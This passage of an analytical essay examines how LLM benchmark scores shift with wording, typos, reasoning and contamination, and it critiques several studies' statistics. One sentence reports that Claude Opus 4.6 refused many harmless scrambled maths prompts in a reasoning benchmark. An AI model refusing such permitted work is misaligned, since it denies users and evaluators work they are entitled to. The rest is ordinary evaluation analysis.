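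$$V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(1-q_i)$$

The variance due to difficulty measures how far the questions differ from one another in their average results, where $\bar q$ is the average of $q_i$ over all questions:

$$V_{\text{difficulty}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-\bar q)^2$$

The two add up to the total variance, $\bar q(1-\bar q)$. The brittleness score is the share of the total that comes from wording:

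$$\Pi = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{prompt}}+V_{\text{difficulty}}}$$

Because the score is a share, it can rise when a model becomes more reliable. Consider two invented models:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 90% | 50% |
| Questions always wrong | 0% | 30% |
| Questions right under half the wordings | 10% | 20% |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Variance due to wording | 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.050 |
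| Total variance | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| Brittleness score | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The strong model changes its answer on half as many questions, yet its score is more than twice as high. It gets nearly everything right, so the questions hardly differ in difficulty for it, and the few answers that change account for most of the remaining variation. A user would still prefer the strong model because it is both more accurate and more consistent. The score therefore can't show whether stronger models are less robust unless one also looks at the variance due to wording on its own.

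In the results, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and for more than about a quarter in the commercial ones, whose total variance was also lower. Even a quarter is a large share. In a model with an average accuracy of 77%, about Claude's level, it would be equivalent to wording deciding the result on 18% of the questions, with right and wrong answers equally likely. Claude's average drop of 1.5 points would then be the net result of many answers changing from right to wrong and nearly as many changing from wrong to right.

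The same calculation for benchmarks found that wording accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation: many models have reached a similar level on these benchmarks, so the remaining differences between them reflect robustness to wording more than knowledge. The strong model in the example shows how wording's share of the variance could rise with no increase in flips.

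Guessing, like saturation, could also produce a high brittleness score. If a model guessed afresh at every wording of a four-option question, its expected accuracy would be 25% on every question, so none of the variance would come from difficulty and its brittleness score would be 1. GPQA is hard enough that the smaller models may well be guessing at much of it. ARC, which has school science questions, should be closer to saturation, but difficulty accounted for most of the variance there. A high score can therefore mean that a benchmark is too easy or too hard, and readers need the accuracies to tell which.

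Random variation between runs also raises the score. The formula assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose the strong model's unstable 10% were questions on which its answer also changed when the same prompt was repeated. Its sensitivity to wording would be zero, but its brittleness score would still be 0.53.

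Commercial models vary in this way. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, measured the gap between how often models were right and how consistently they were right. The gap was 7.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, although Haiku was more accurate.

The remedy is to run every wording several times and average the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied the same kind of decomposition to repeated runs and found that randomness in the models' answers usually matters more than the choice of questions in comparisons of two models. Averaging can remove this randomness, but not the effect of the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 questions, two models typically have to differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if each is run once and their results are treated as separate samples. Comparing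 the models question by question and averaging over runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers has a chance to work out what a garbled question means. To test this, Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer with and without step-by-step reasoning, under the word-level changes that did the most harm: typing errors, deleted words and runs of spaces. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With reasoning, it fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38. (These accuracies are higher than Claude's 78.64% in the main results, probably because this analysis left out answers that the program could not read and gave more weight to the larger benchmarks.)

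Reasoning reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about 15%. The effect was statistically significant across 83,870 pairs of answers, but a user would hardly notice it. Reasoning raised accuracy itself by a little more, since Claude answered 4.1% of the questions correctly only with reasoning and 1.7% only without it.

GPT-5, this time in its thinking mode, graded Claude's written reasoning from 0 to 100. The grades were 2 to 3 points lower for the altered questions, and correct answers tended to come with better reasoning. Romanou and colleagues infer that reasoning protects a model mainly when the change to the question has not damaged the reasoning. The grades are consistent with this but do not prove it, because a hard question can lead to both poor reasoning and a wrong answer.

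In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect in a newer model, GPT-5.4. They tested it with its built-in reasoning turned off and with it set to high. They altered one word in ten, either replacing a letter with a neighboring one on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. They used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physics), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The table shows the drops in percentage points.

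| Benchmark | Wrong key, no reasoning | Wrong key, reasoning | Swapped letters, no reasoning | Swapped letters, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

On clean text the two settings were almost equally accurate, at 90.8% without reasoning and 90.5% with it, so starting accuracy does not explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it.

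I would expect a difference this size to need more than 400 questions to settle.

The 5.4-point gap under wrong-key errors has a standard error of 2 to 3 points by a rough calculation, so it is only suggestive. It also depends heavily on HellaSwag. Without that benchmark, the average loss is 10.3 points with reasoning off and 12 points with it on. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss.

The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they used different models, benchmarks and rates of error. Claude also wrote out its reasoning because the prompt told it to, while GPT-5.4's reasoning was built in. The Claude result is far more precise because it comes from many more questions. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tested models that use tools, gives some further evidence that reasoning can do harm. Thinking models had lower robustness scores than non-thinking ones in most scenarios.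 In their reasoning, they often failed to filter out the noise and made up facts to explain it. The researchers attribute this to training data from which developers had removed such noise.

GPT-4o's results on GSM8K show that the size of a drop in accuracy can mislead. With swapped letters in the questions, the model lost 2 percentage points when it answered directly and 20 when it reasoned step by step. But reasoning had raised its accuracy on clean text from 42% to 90%, so it had many more right answers to lose. On the misspelled questions, it still scored 70% with reasoning and 40% without it.

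### Why a misspelling does damage

People easily read past most typing errors, but a misspelled word often breaks into several unusual tokens when a language model receives it. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions per benchmark and three repetitions. Swapping letters in one word out of ten lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.5% to 56.9%. Fillers such as "um" and "you know" lengthened the prompts but left accuracy almost unchanged, so extra length does not explain the drop.

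Errors that imitate a scanner's misreadings split words into even more pieces than swapped letters did, but they hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the model had often seen those pieces in training.

The researchers then looked at attention, which determines how much weight a model gives each token in its input. Fragments of misspelled words attracted a large share of the attention. In an experiment on GSM8K, the researchers gave the models misspelled questions but replaced parts of the models' processing with those from the correctly spelled version. Restoring the attention pattern alone made three of the four models significantly worse, because it directed them to tokens that were still wrong. Restoring both the attention and the token contents recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three models, but Qwen3.5-9B showed no significant recovery.

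The effect of an error depends heavily on its location. In problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, misspellings in the relevant part lowered scores by 21 points, while misspellings in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5. When swapped characters were in a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise.

That last result shows a flaw in the test. Swapping the digits of 14 gives 41, which changes the problem and its answer, so a model that solves the new problem correctly gets no credit. The GSM8K losses that Zhu and colleagues report, including GPT-5.4's drops of 15 and 23 points, therefore combine failures to read misspelled words with failures caused by changes that no reader could have undone. Brittlebench avoids some of these changes by leaving equations unaltered.

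Correcting the text before the model answered did not reliably help. A spell-checker recovered 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's loss from wrong-key errors on BoolQ, but it increased the loss from swapped letters on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it, because it replaced some misspelled words with the wrong words. Asking the model to correct the prompt first recovered half of the loss from wrong-key errors on GSM8K, but lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote the passages that the questions were about.

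## Reworded mathematics problems: why high scorers have more to lose

Unlike a typing error, rewording can leave a question as clean as the original. In *The Wording Effect* (August 2026), researchers at IBM presented BenchDrift, a program that rewords benchmark questions and counts how many answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. They reported that weak models gained more from rewording than they lost, while strong models lost far more than they gained.

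The eight models tested were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had between 7 and 34 billion parameters. None was a frontier model, so "strong" here means strong for a fairly small model. The questions came from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems.

### How BenchDrift rewords a problem

BenchDrift first checks which of twenty properties a problem has, such as numbers, dates, quotation marks or named people and things. Some rewordings require certain properties. For example, the program converts a time from the 12-hour to the 24-hour clock only if the problem contains one. Others, such as a change of tone, suit any problem. A language model then writes the variants, and a second one, the validator, discards those that no longer mean the same as the original. The tested model answers the remaining variants, always choosing its most probable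 next token, and a third language model judges whether each answer is correct. The researchers made about 20 variants per problem and used roughly 13 to measure how often answers changed.

The rewordings fall into four groups. Linguistic rewordings can turn a problem into a story or a hypothetical case, pragmatic ones change the tone or the supposed speaker, and structural ones change the layout or recast the problem as a programming task. Referential rewordings were meant to convert dates, fractions, units and the like, but these three benchmarks rarely contain them, so in practice this group replaced one named person or thing with another.

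In one of the researchers' examples, apples cost 3 dollars and oranges cost 5, and the model has to work out that John spends 22 dollars on four apples and two oranges. Qwen3-8B got this right when a variant asked for the total in a single compact sentence and when another told a short story about John's trip to the store. It got it wrong when the prices and quantities appeared as program variables, when the sale moved to a farmers' market, and when the problem began with "Suppose", although the calculation was the same in all five variants.

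### Losses and gains

The table gives the main results as percentages of all questions. A question counts as lost if the model got the original wording right and at least one variant wrong, and as gained if it got the original wrong and at least one variant right.

| Model | GSM8K lost | GSM8K gained | MMLU lost | MMLU gained | MATH-Hard lost | MATH-Hard gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.8 | 4.2 | 57.8 | 15.8 | 45.6 | 31.8 |
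| Phi-4 | 55.2 | 5.8 | 59.2 | 15.0 | 43.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 | 10.6 | 52.8 | 26.8 | 41.6 | 33.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 71.0 | 12.0 | 50.8 | 30.6 | 40.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 14.8 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 40.8 | 51.0 | 23.4 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Granite-34B-Code | 46.6 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 46.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.6 | 42.8 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 9.0 | 37.6 |

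Losses minus gains rose almost linearly with reported accuracy (correlation 0.98). The researchers concluded that models remain sensitive to phrasing as they improve, but the effect shifts from net gains to net losses. They also concluded that the best models' scores on a benchmark depend most on the wording they happened to receive.

The second conclusion does not fit the GSM8K columns. Losses and gains add up to the share of questions on which wording made any difference, which was 61% for GPT-OSS-20B and 88% for Mistral-7B. The average over the whole table is 74.7%, which the researchers describe as the span of accuracy under different valid phrasings. Neither this figure nor the gap that Cao and colleagues found between best and worst wordings measures the difference between any two ways of writing.

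The net effect of rewording also changes sign within a single model. Llama-3.1-8B lost 49 points more than it gained on GSM8K but gained 18 points more than it lost on MATH-Hard. The model need not be less fragile on MATH-Hard, because it started with far fewer right answers to lose there.

### The room to fall

A little algebra shows how much of the pattern follows from the starting scores alone. Let $A$ be a model's reported accuracy, $a$ the share of its right answers that at least one rewording breaks, and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that at least one rewording repairs. Then

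$$\text{lost} = aA \qquad\qquad \text{gained} = b(1-A)$$

$$\text{lost} - \text{gained} = (a+b)A - b$$

If rewording affected every model in exactly the same way, so that $a$ and $b$ never changed, the difference would still rise with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy would be exactly 1. This is because a better model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The difference is negative when accuracy is below $b/(a+b)$ and positive above that. If $a$ and $b$ are both 80%, a model with 30% accuracy loses 24 points and gains 56, while a model with 90% accuracy loses 72 and gains 8. These two equally fragile models reproduce the reported pattern, including the change of sign.

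The correlation of 0.98 is therefore no evidence that stronger models are more fragile. For that we need $a$ and $b$ themselves, which follow from the reported accuracies. Here they are for the highest scorer on GSM8K and for Mistral-7B:

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 94.8% | 48.4% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 38.0% | 2.8% |
| Points lost | 56.8 | 45.6 |
| Share of right answers broken ($a$) | 60% | 94% |
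| Share of wrong answers repaired ($b$) | 81% | 83% |

GPT-OSS-20B loses 11 more points than Mistral-7B, but it loses a much smaller share of its right answers, and its worst-case accuracy is more than 13 times as high. Rewording corrects about the same share of both models' wrong answers, although GPT-OSS-20B's share, 81%, is a rough figure because it had so few wrong answers.

Even measured in percentage points, the best model did not lose the most. Granite-3.3-8B lost 71 points on GSM8K and gained 12 on questions it had first got wrong. Its reported accuracy was therefore at most 88%, so rewording must have turned at least 81% of its right answers wrong.

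A 57-point loss still matters, and the algebra doesn't explain why a correct answer becomes wrong. For example, $a$ would rise if a model had memorized the benchmark's original wording, just as it would if the model understood the problems poorly.

The same arithmetic applies when models review their own answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that if a model starts with high accuracy, spoiling a small share of its right answers can cancel out fixing a much larger share of its wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which covers systems that carry out tasks over many steps, gives one way to adjust for the effect of accuracy. It measures consistency by comparing the variance between repeated runs with the maximum possible at the given accuracy.

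Accuracy can also limit how many answers are able to change. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, reordered the options of multiple-choice questions so that each option appeared once in every position, and counted the questions on which a model's chosen option changed. With $K$ options there are $K$ orders, and a model that changes its choice must be wrong in at least one of them. If $A$ is accuracy over all the orders, then

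$$\text{share of questions that change} \le K(1-A)$$

A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can therefore change its choice on at most 20% of them. Across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, more accurate models changed their choices on a smaller share of questions (a rank correlation of −0.95). This relation also held where the limit had no effect, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the more accurate models in this test were steadier.

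### More wordings, lower worst-case accuracy

A fall from 94.8% to 38.0% sounds like a collapse, but much of it comes from the number of attempts to break each answer. If each of $n$ rewordings independently breaks a share $p$ of the right answers, the share that survives all of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

About 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's right answers survived in BenchDrift. A $p$ of 4.5% gives that share with $n$ = 20 rewordings, and a $p$ of 6.8% gives it with 13. A user who asks a question once uses only one wording, so at rates like these they would hardly notice a difference.

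Real variants are not independent, because some problems flip easily when reworded and others almost never do. The researchers measured this indirectly when they studied how many variants an audit needs. With the full set, 67.2% of problems showed at least one flip in either direction. One variant revealed 30% of those problems, five revealed 74%, eight revealed 88% and ten revealed 93%. One variant therefore revealed about a fifth of all problems. If the variants had been independent, five would have revealed about two thirds of all problems and ten nearly nine tenths, but the actual figures were half and 62%.

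When variants tend to cause errors on the same questions, more answers stay correct across all variants than the formula predicts. The average loss in accuracy from one rewording of GPT-OSS-20B's questions was therefore probably greater than 4.5%.

In their test of complete requests, Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat's worst-case win rate fell from 29.2% with one wording of each request to 14.0% with five and 9.4% with eleven.

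### The same test with fewer, more carefully checked wordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K, using about eight paraphrases per question, all plain rewrites or changes of tone. The model scored 94.0% on the original questions and 89.1% on the average wording, and it got 66.9% of questions right under every wording. It therefore lost 29% of its right answers, less than half the 60% lost in BenchDrift. Fewer rewordings and milder ones would each lower the figure.

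In this test, the weaker models lost more, both in percentage points and as a share of their right answers. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 62.7% to 22.2%, a loss of 40.5 points and 65% of its right answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 were both tested on an easy benchmark and a hard one, SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts.

| Benchmark | Model | Original wording | Right under every wording | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
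|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 70.0% | 24.0 | 26% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 80.6% | 43.4% | 37.2 | 46% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 13.3 | 35% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 2.1% | 7.0 | 77% |

GPT-4.1 lost fewer points than GPT-3.5 on GSM8K but more on SimpleQA. GPT-3.5 started with only 9.1 points on SimpleQA, so it could not have lost as many as GPT-4.1 even if its score had fallen to zero. On both benchmarks, GPT-4.1 lost a smaller share of its original score. Whether the stronger model loses more points can therefore depend on how hard the benchmark is.

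### Which rewordings broke answers

With results pooled over all eight models, the most harmful of BenchDrift's 32 rewordings split a problem into a series of smaller explicit questions, which turned 48.9% of right answers wrong. Recasting the problem as programming did so for 41.2%, telling it as a story for 27.9% and adding white space for 11.7%. Unlike the figures in the main table, each of these covers one kind of rewording and counts only answers that were originally right.

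The rewordings that broke the most right answers were generally not the ones that corrected the most wrong answers. Only the programming version was in the top eight for both, and it corrected 21.6% of wrong answers. Changing the supposed speaker often broke right answers and seldom corrected wrong ones. Writing a problem in symbols corrected 20.1% of wrong answers but broke 25.3% of right ones.

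The same kinds of rewording tended to be harmful across models. When the rewordings were ranked by damage for each model, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.77. Cao and colleagues found only weak agreement among seven models about which paraphrase of a request was worse (0.24 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), but they compared individual paraphrases, while BenchDrift's ranking averages each kind of rewording over many problems. Story versions may be harder for models in general even if the particular stories that cause trouble differ from model to model.

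The IBM researchers take the agreement across models to mean that fragility depends on the rewording and not on the model. That seems too strong, since GPT-OSS-20B lost 60% of its right answers on GSM8K and Mistral-7B lost 94%. Some of the agreement may also arise because a kind of rewording that often causes judging errors or changes the task will look harmful for every model. For example, a problem split into several questions can produce several answers, which the judge must compare with a reference that contains only one.

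They also tested two other explanations. One was that rewording makes problems harder or easier, and they used length as a rough guide to difficulty. Damage was lowest, at 19.6% of right answers, when the length stayed about the same. It rose to 28.9% when the problem got shorter and to 34.7% when it more than doubled in length. They argue that this rules out problems simply becoming easier. That is fair, but damage would also rise in both cases if bigger edits were more likely to change the meaning, because a shorter version can drop a condition and a longer one can add something misleading.

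The other was that rewording makes right answers wrong only when the model was unsure of them. They measured confidence by the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its original answer. When this was below 0.85, 38.1% of right answers became wrong after rewording, compared with 18.5% when it was at least 0.95. So confidence helps predict which answers will stay right, but high confidence doesn't guarantee it. In their test of option order, Ok and colleagues similarly found that changes were concentrated on questions whose two leading options had nearly equal probabilities.

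### Errors by the validator and the judge

BenchDrift uses language models to write the variants, check them and mark the answers. The results changed only slightly when the researchers swapped the models in these roles, so the findings are unlikely to come from one unusual judge model. However, no human checked whether the variants kept the meaning of the original problems or whether the judge marked the answers correctly, and different models may make the same mistakes. Some of the models in these roles also came from the same families as the models under test.

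The researchers call the lack of a human check the most important open question about their exact numbers. They are particularly concerned that a judge might grade answers to variants more or less leniently than answers to originals, which would distort the balance between losses and gains.

When a score counts only the worst result over many wordings, even a low rate of errors in the test can lower it a lot. Suppose a model's answers never depended on wording, but 4.5% of variants were faulty or the judge mismarked 4.5% of the answers. Over 20 variants, if the errors were independent, 60% of the right answers would appear to break, as many as GPT-OSS-20B lost. Nothing suggests that errors explain the whole loss, but the validator and judge would need error rates well below 4.5% for the worst-case figure to be reliable.

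Even good automatic checks can miss faulty paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues had people examine about 1,250 pairs of questions, and on GSM8K their judgments agreed with the automatic check 92.4% of the time. If the other 7.6% were all faulty paraphrases, nearly half of the questions would have at least one faulty version among their eight paraphrases, though many of these faults would not change the answer. When the researchers required two models to approve each paraphrase, agreement with people rose to about 97.7%, and a large gap between best-case and worst-case accuracy remained.

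One result in BenchDrift looks wrong for another reason. Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% on the original GSM8K questions, but Faghih and colleagues measured 93.2% for the same model without extended reasoning and 95.9% with it. The choice of questions can't explain a 45-point gap. A limit on answer length could have cut off the model's working, or the program could have failed to read its final answers, but this is a guess. The same problem may also explain why Qwen3-8B could add up the cost of John's fruit in a story but not after the word "Suppose". It probably also makes Qwen3-8B look like a weak model with much to gain on GSM8K, when it is a strong one.

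BenchDrift ran each wording only once. It removed the randomness in choosing tokens, but this does not guarantee identical answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a fixed prompt, also without random token choice, in vLLM, the software that BenchDrift used to run its models. When vLLM processed eight copies of the prompt together instead of one alone, the output changed from the 58th token on. Such differences come from rounding, and they can be large enough to change a model's score. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), one reasoning model's accuracy on 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of up to 9% across different hardware and batch settings. Some of the 11.7% of right answers that became wrong when BenchDrift added white space may therefore have changed because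 of rounding alone, and running the original wording several times would have shown how many.

### Beyond small open models

Other tests of changes that preserve meaning give mixed results on whether larger models lose more. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), larger models lost more on MMLU but less on two other tasks. *Magenta* (2026) paraphrased the 2026 AIME problems, and a model with 375 billion parameters fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, while one with 7 billion fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. The competition has 30 problems, so the larger model lost one problem and the smaller model lost three.

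Frontier models would have the most to lose by BenchDrift's arithmetic, because they get nearly everything right on benchmarks like GSM8K. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models and five open-weight models on earlier AIME problems. They scrambled the problems rather than rewording them, using 13 reversible methods such as spelling every word backwards, and told the models how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while some open-weight models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could have solved them.

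## Questions whose usual wording may have been memorised

BenchDrift's arithmetic explains why high scorers can lose more points, but not why a model that answers a question correctly can get it wrong when it is reworded. One possible reason is that the model saw the original question in training. Most benchmarks are public, and their questions get into training data through copies of the benchmark files, blog posts, teaching materials and practice questions. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may recognize a question and recall the answer, so its score partly measures how well it remembers the original wording.

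If memorised wording is a major cause of prompt sensitivity, rewording questions should lower scores more on older benchmarks, which have had longer to spread online, and the drop should grow as the wording moves further from the original. High-scoring models should also lose a larger share of their right answers than low-scoring ones, because a larger part of their score would come from memory.

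### Models have seen some of the questions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives direct evidence that leading models had seen benchmark tasks in training. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

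Training on test questions can raise scores a lot. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. But training on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so a high score alone does not indicate contamination.

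### Six models on reworded MMLU questions

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested whether accuracy falls as the wording of MMLU questions becomes less familiar. They took about 100 questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each: a paraphrase in entirely different words, and an indirect reference that described the people or things in the question instead of naming them.

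| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect reference | Points lost, original to indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% | 3.2 |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% | 7.0 |

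At first sight, these results are what contamination would produce. The two best models lost the most, and the average fell further with indirect references than with paraphrases. Reddy M and Karmakar call Qwen's loss the clearest sign in the experiment that a model relied on surface patterns.

However, GPT-4o's apparent robustness probably comes from a mistake in the data. Every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 96, except the original-wording scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Those match 10 and 9 right answers out of 17, which is about the number of questions in one subject. The paper's breakdown by subject also gives an average of 66.0% for the original questions, not 61.5%, although the averages for indirect references agree. If the breakdown and the other four models' scores are right, the two OpenAI models averaged about 69% on the original questions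 and lost about 15 points, as much as Qwen and Llama. The overall loss would then be 11.5 points, and the link between high scores and large losses would be much weaker.

DeepSeek-R1's 29.2% is also suspicious, because it is close to the 25% expected from guessing and far below what the other large models scored.

Even a correct table would not show whether the models had memorized the questions or the new versions were harder. An indirect reference adds a step, because the model must work out who or what the description refers to. That step can't explain most of the loss in Qwen and Llama, which lost about 13.5 points on plain paraphrases and only one more on indirect references. Memorized wording could explain most of the loss, but so could faulty paraphrases, and Reddy M and Karmakar do not report checking that the answers stayed the same. In Brittlebench, which also tested Llama 3.3 70B,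 the expert-rated paraphrases lowered the open models' scores very little.

They do offer two other kinds of evidence for memorization. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found much of the question's wording together with its answer for 13.8% of them. They also argue that rewording did the most damage in the subjects with the most questions online, law and ethics, which each lost 19.8 points. But the reworded questions came from Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, neither of which is among the 15 MMLU subjects with the most matches, so the argument relies on related subjects such as Professional Accounting and Philosophy. The search covered only nine questions per subject, so Philosophy's match rate of 66.7% represents six questions. Questions about law and moral dilemmas also depend on small details, which a careless paraphrase can easily change.

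In the other test, they hid either a wrong answer option or one word of the question and asked the models to fill it in. They counted a question as contaminated if a model restored the exact word or at least half of the option, and 72.5% of questions met this criterion. Models can often do this without having seen the question. A missing word may be obvious from the rest of the sentence, and the options in Moral Scenarios are the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", so anyone can deduce the hidden one. The study has no comparison with newly written questions, which would have shown how often models guess correctly.

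DeepSeek-R1 never restored a word or option exactly, but it matched at least half of the hidden option 76.6% of the time, more than any other model. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the content of the questions without their wording. It seems more likely that the program failed to separate R1's answers from its reasoning. A long text that included the reasoning would often contain half the words of an option but never match it exactly. The same fault could also have lowered R1's accuracy on the original questions.

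### Benchmark age and model rankings

A much larger experiment gives a better estimate of the typical drop. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, leaving the answer options unchanged. The questions came from six benchmarks published between 2017 and 2020. They tested 34 models, mostly open ones, ranging from BLOOM-560M to Mistral Large.

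Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher with the original wording, five scored about the same and one scored lower. These counts show the direction of the change but not its size, because MMLU has enough questions for even a small drop to be detectable. Average accuracy over all models and benchmarks fell from about 59% with the original wording to 54% with the paraphrases.

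Rankings hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues compared them using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least about 95% of pairs kept their order. This is partly because the models' average scores ranged so widely, from 24% to 87%. A 5-point drop rarely reverses the order of two models 20 points apart, but rankings of more closely matched models, like the open ones in Brittlebench, can change easily.

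To look for contamination, they compared each benchmark's age with the number of models that did better on its original wording. Older benchmarks tended to have more such models, but the correlation (−0.33 with release date) was not statistically significant. Six benchmarks are too few to detect any but a very strong correlation. They also span only three and a half years, and even the newest, MMLU, came out before any of the 34 models, so all six had time to enter the training data. The comparison could therefore hardly have separated contaminated benchmarks from clean ones.

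The results gave little support to the prediction about high scorers. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones gave the same answer to all versions of a question more often (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the relation was reversed, but several of the weakest had identical scores. This would happen if they always chose the same option number, which would also make their answers perfectly consistent whether or not they were right.

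*RePro* (2026) also found that weaker models often lost more. It tested models on rewritten competition mathematics problems, keeping only those whose answers passed a proof-based check. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest level, and Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 15.1. Some models improved, often because the new version stated the conditions more clearly. A paraphrase can therefore hide contamination if it makes a question easier by as much as losing the familiar wording makes it harder.

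Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret because newer models are usually both more capable and more exposed to old benchmarks. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each question with its own paraphrase, and reaches the conclusion in its title. This method requires paraphrases exactly as hard as the originals.

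### Changing words and changing syntax

How much a paraphrase lowers accuracy depends on what it changes. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms in one version of a benchmark and rearranged sentences in another, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. Across 23 models, the synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 7.72 points, and the rearranged sentences lowered it by 1.64.

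If models depended on having memorized the exact text, rearranging the sentences should have hurt their performance more. They might instead recognize a question by its distinctive words. But the synonyms could also have made the questions harder, as one of the published examples shows. It asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the reworded version, this became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The rewording replaced established psychology terms with unfamiliar phrases, so even a student who had learned the subject properly might hesitate.

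Larger models lost more points on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of size). This may not mean that they had memorized more, because the smallest models scored so close to chance that they had little to lose. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, started at 25.7% and lost 0.9 points. The highest-scoring models did not lose a larger share of their scores. Models that started above 80% lost between 10% and 12% of their score, while those that started between 60% and 70% lost between 11% and 15%.

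The two benchmarks on which larger models lost less were SQuAD, in which the model finds answers in a passage, and AMEGA, a test of medical advice. SQuAD is four years older than MMLU, yet synonyms lowered scores on it by only about 3.4 points. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of age, because SQuAD supplies the passage and the researchers left the answer in it unaltered, so a model relies less on memory.

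### Contamination that a paraphrase does not reveal

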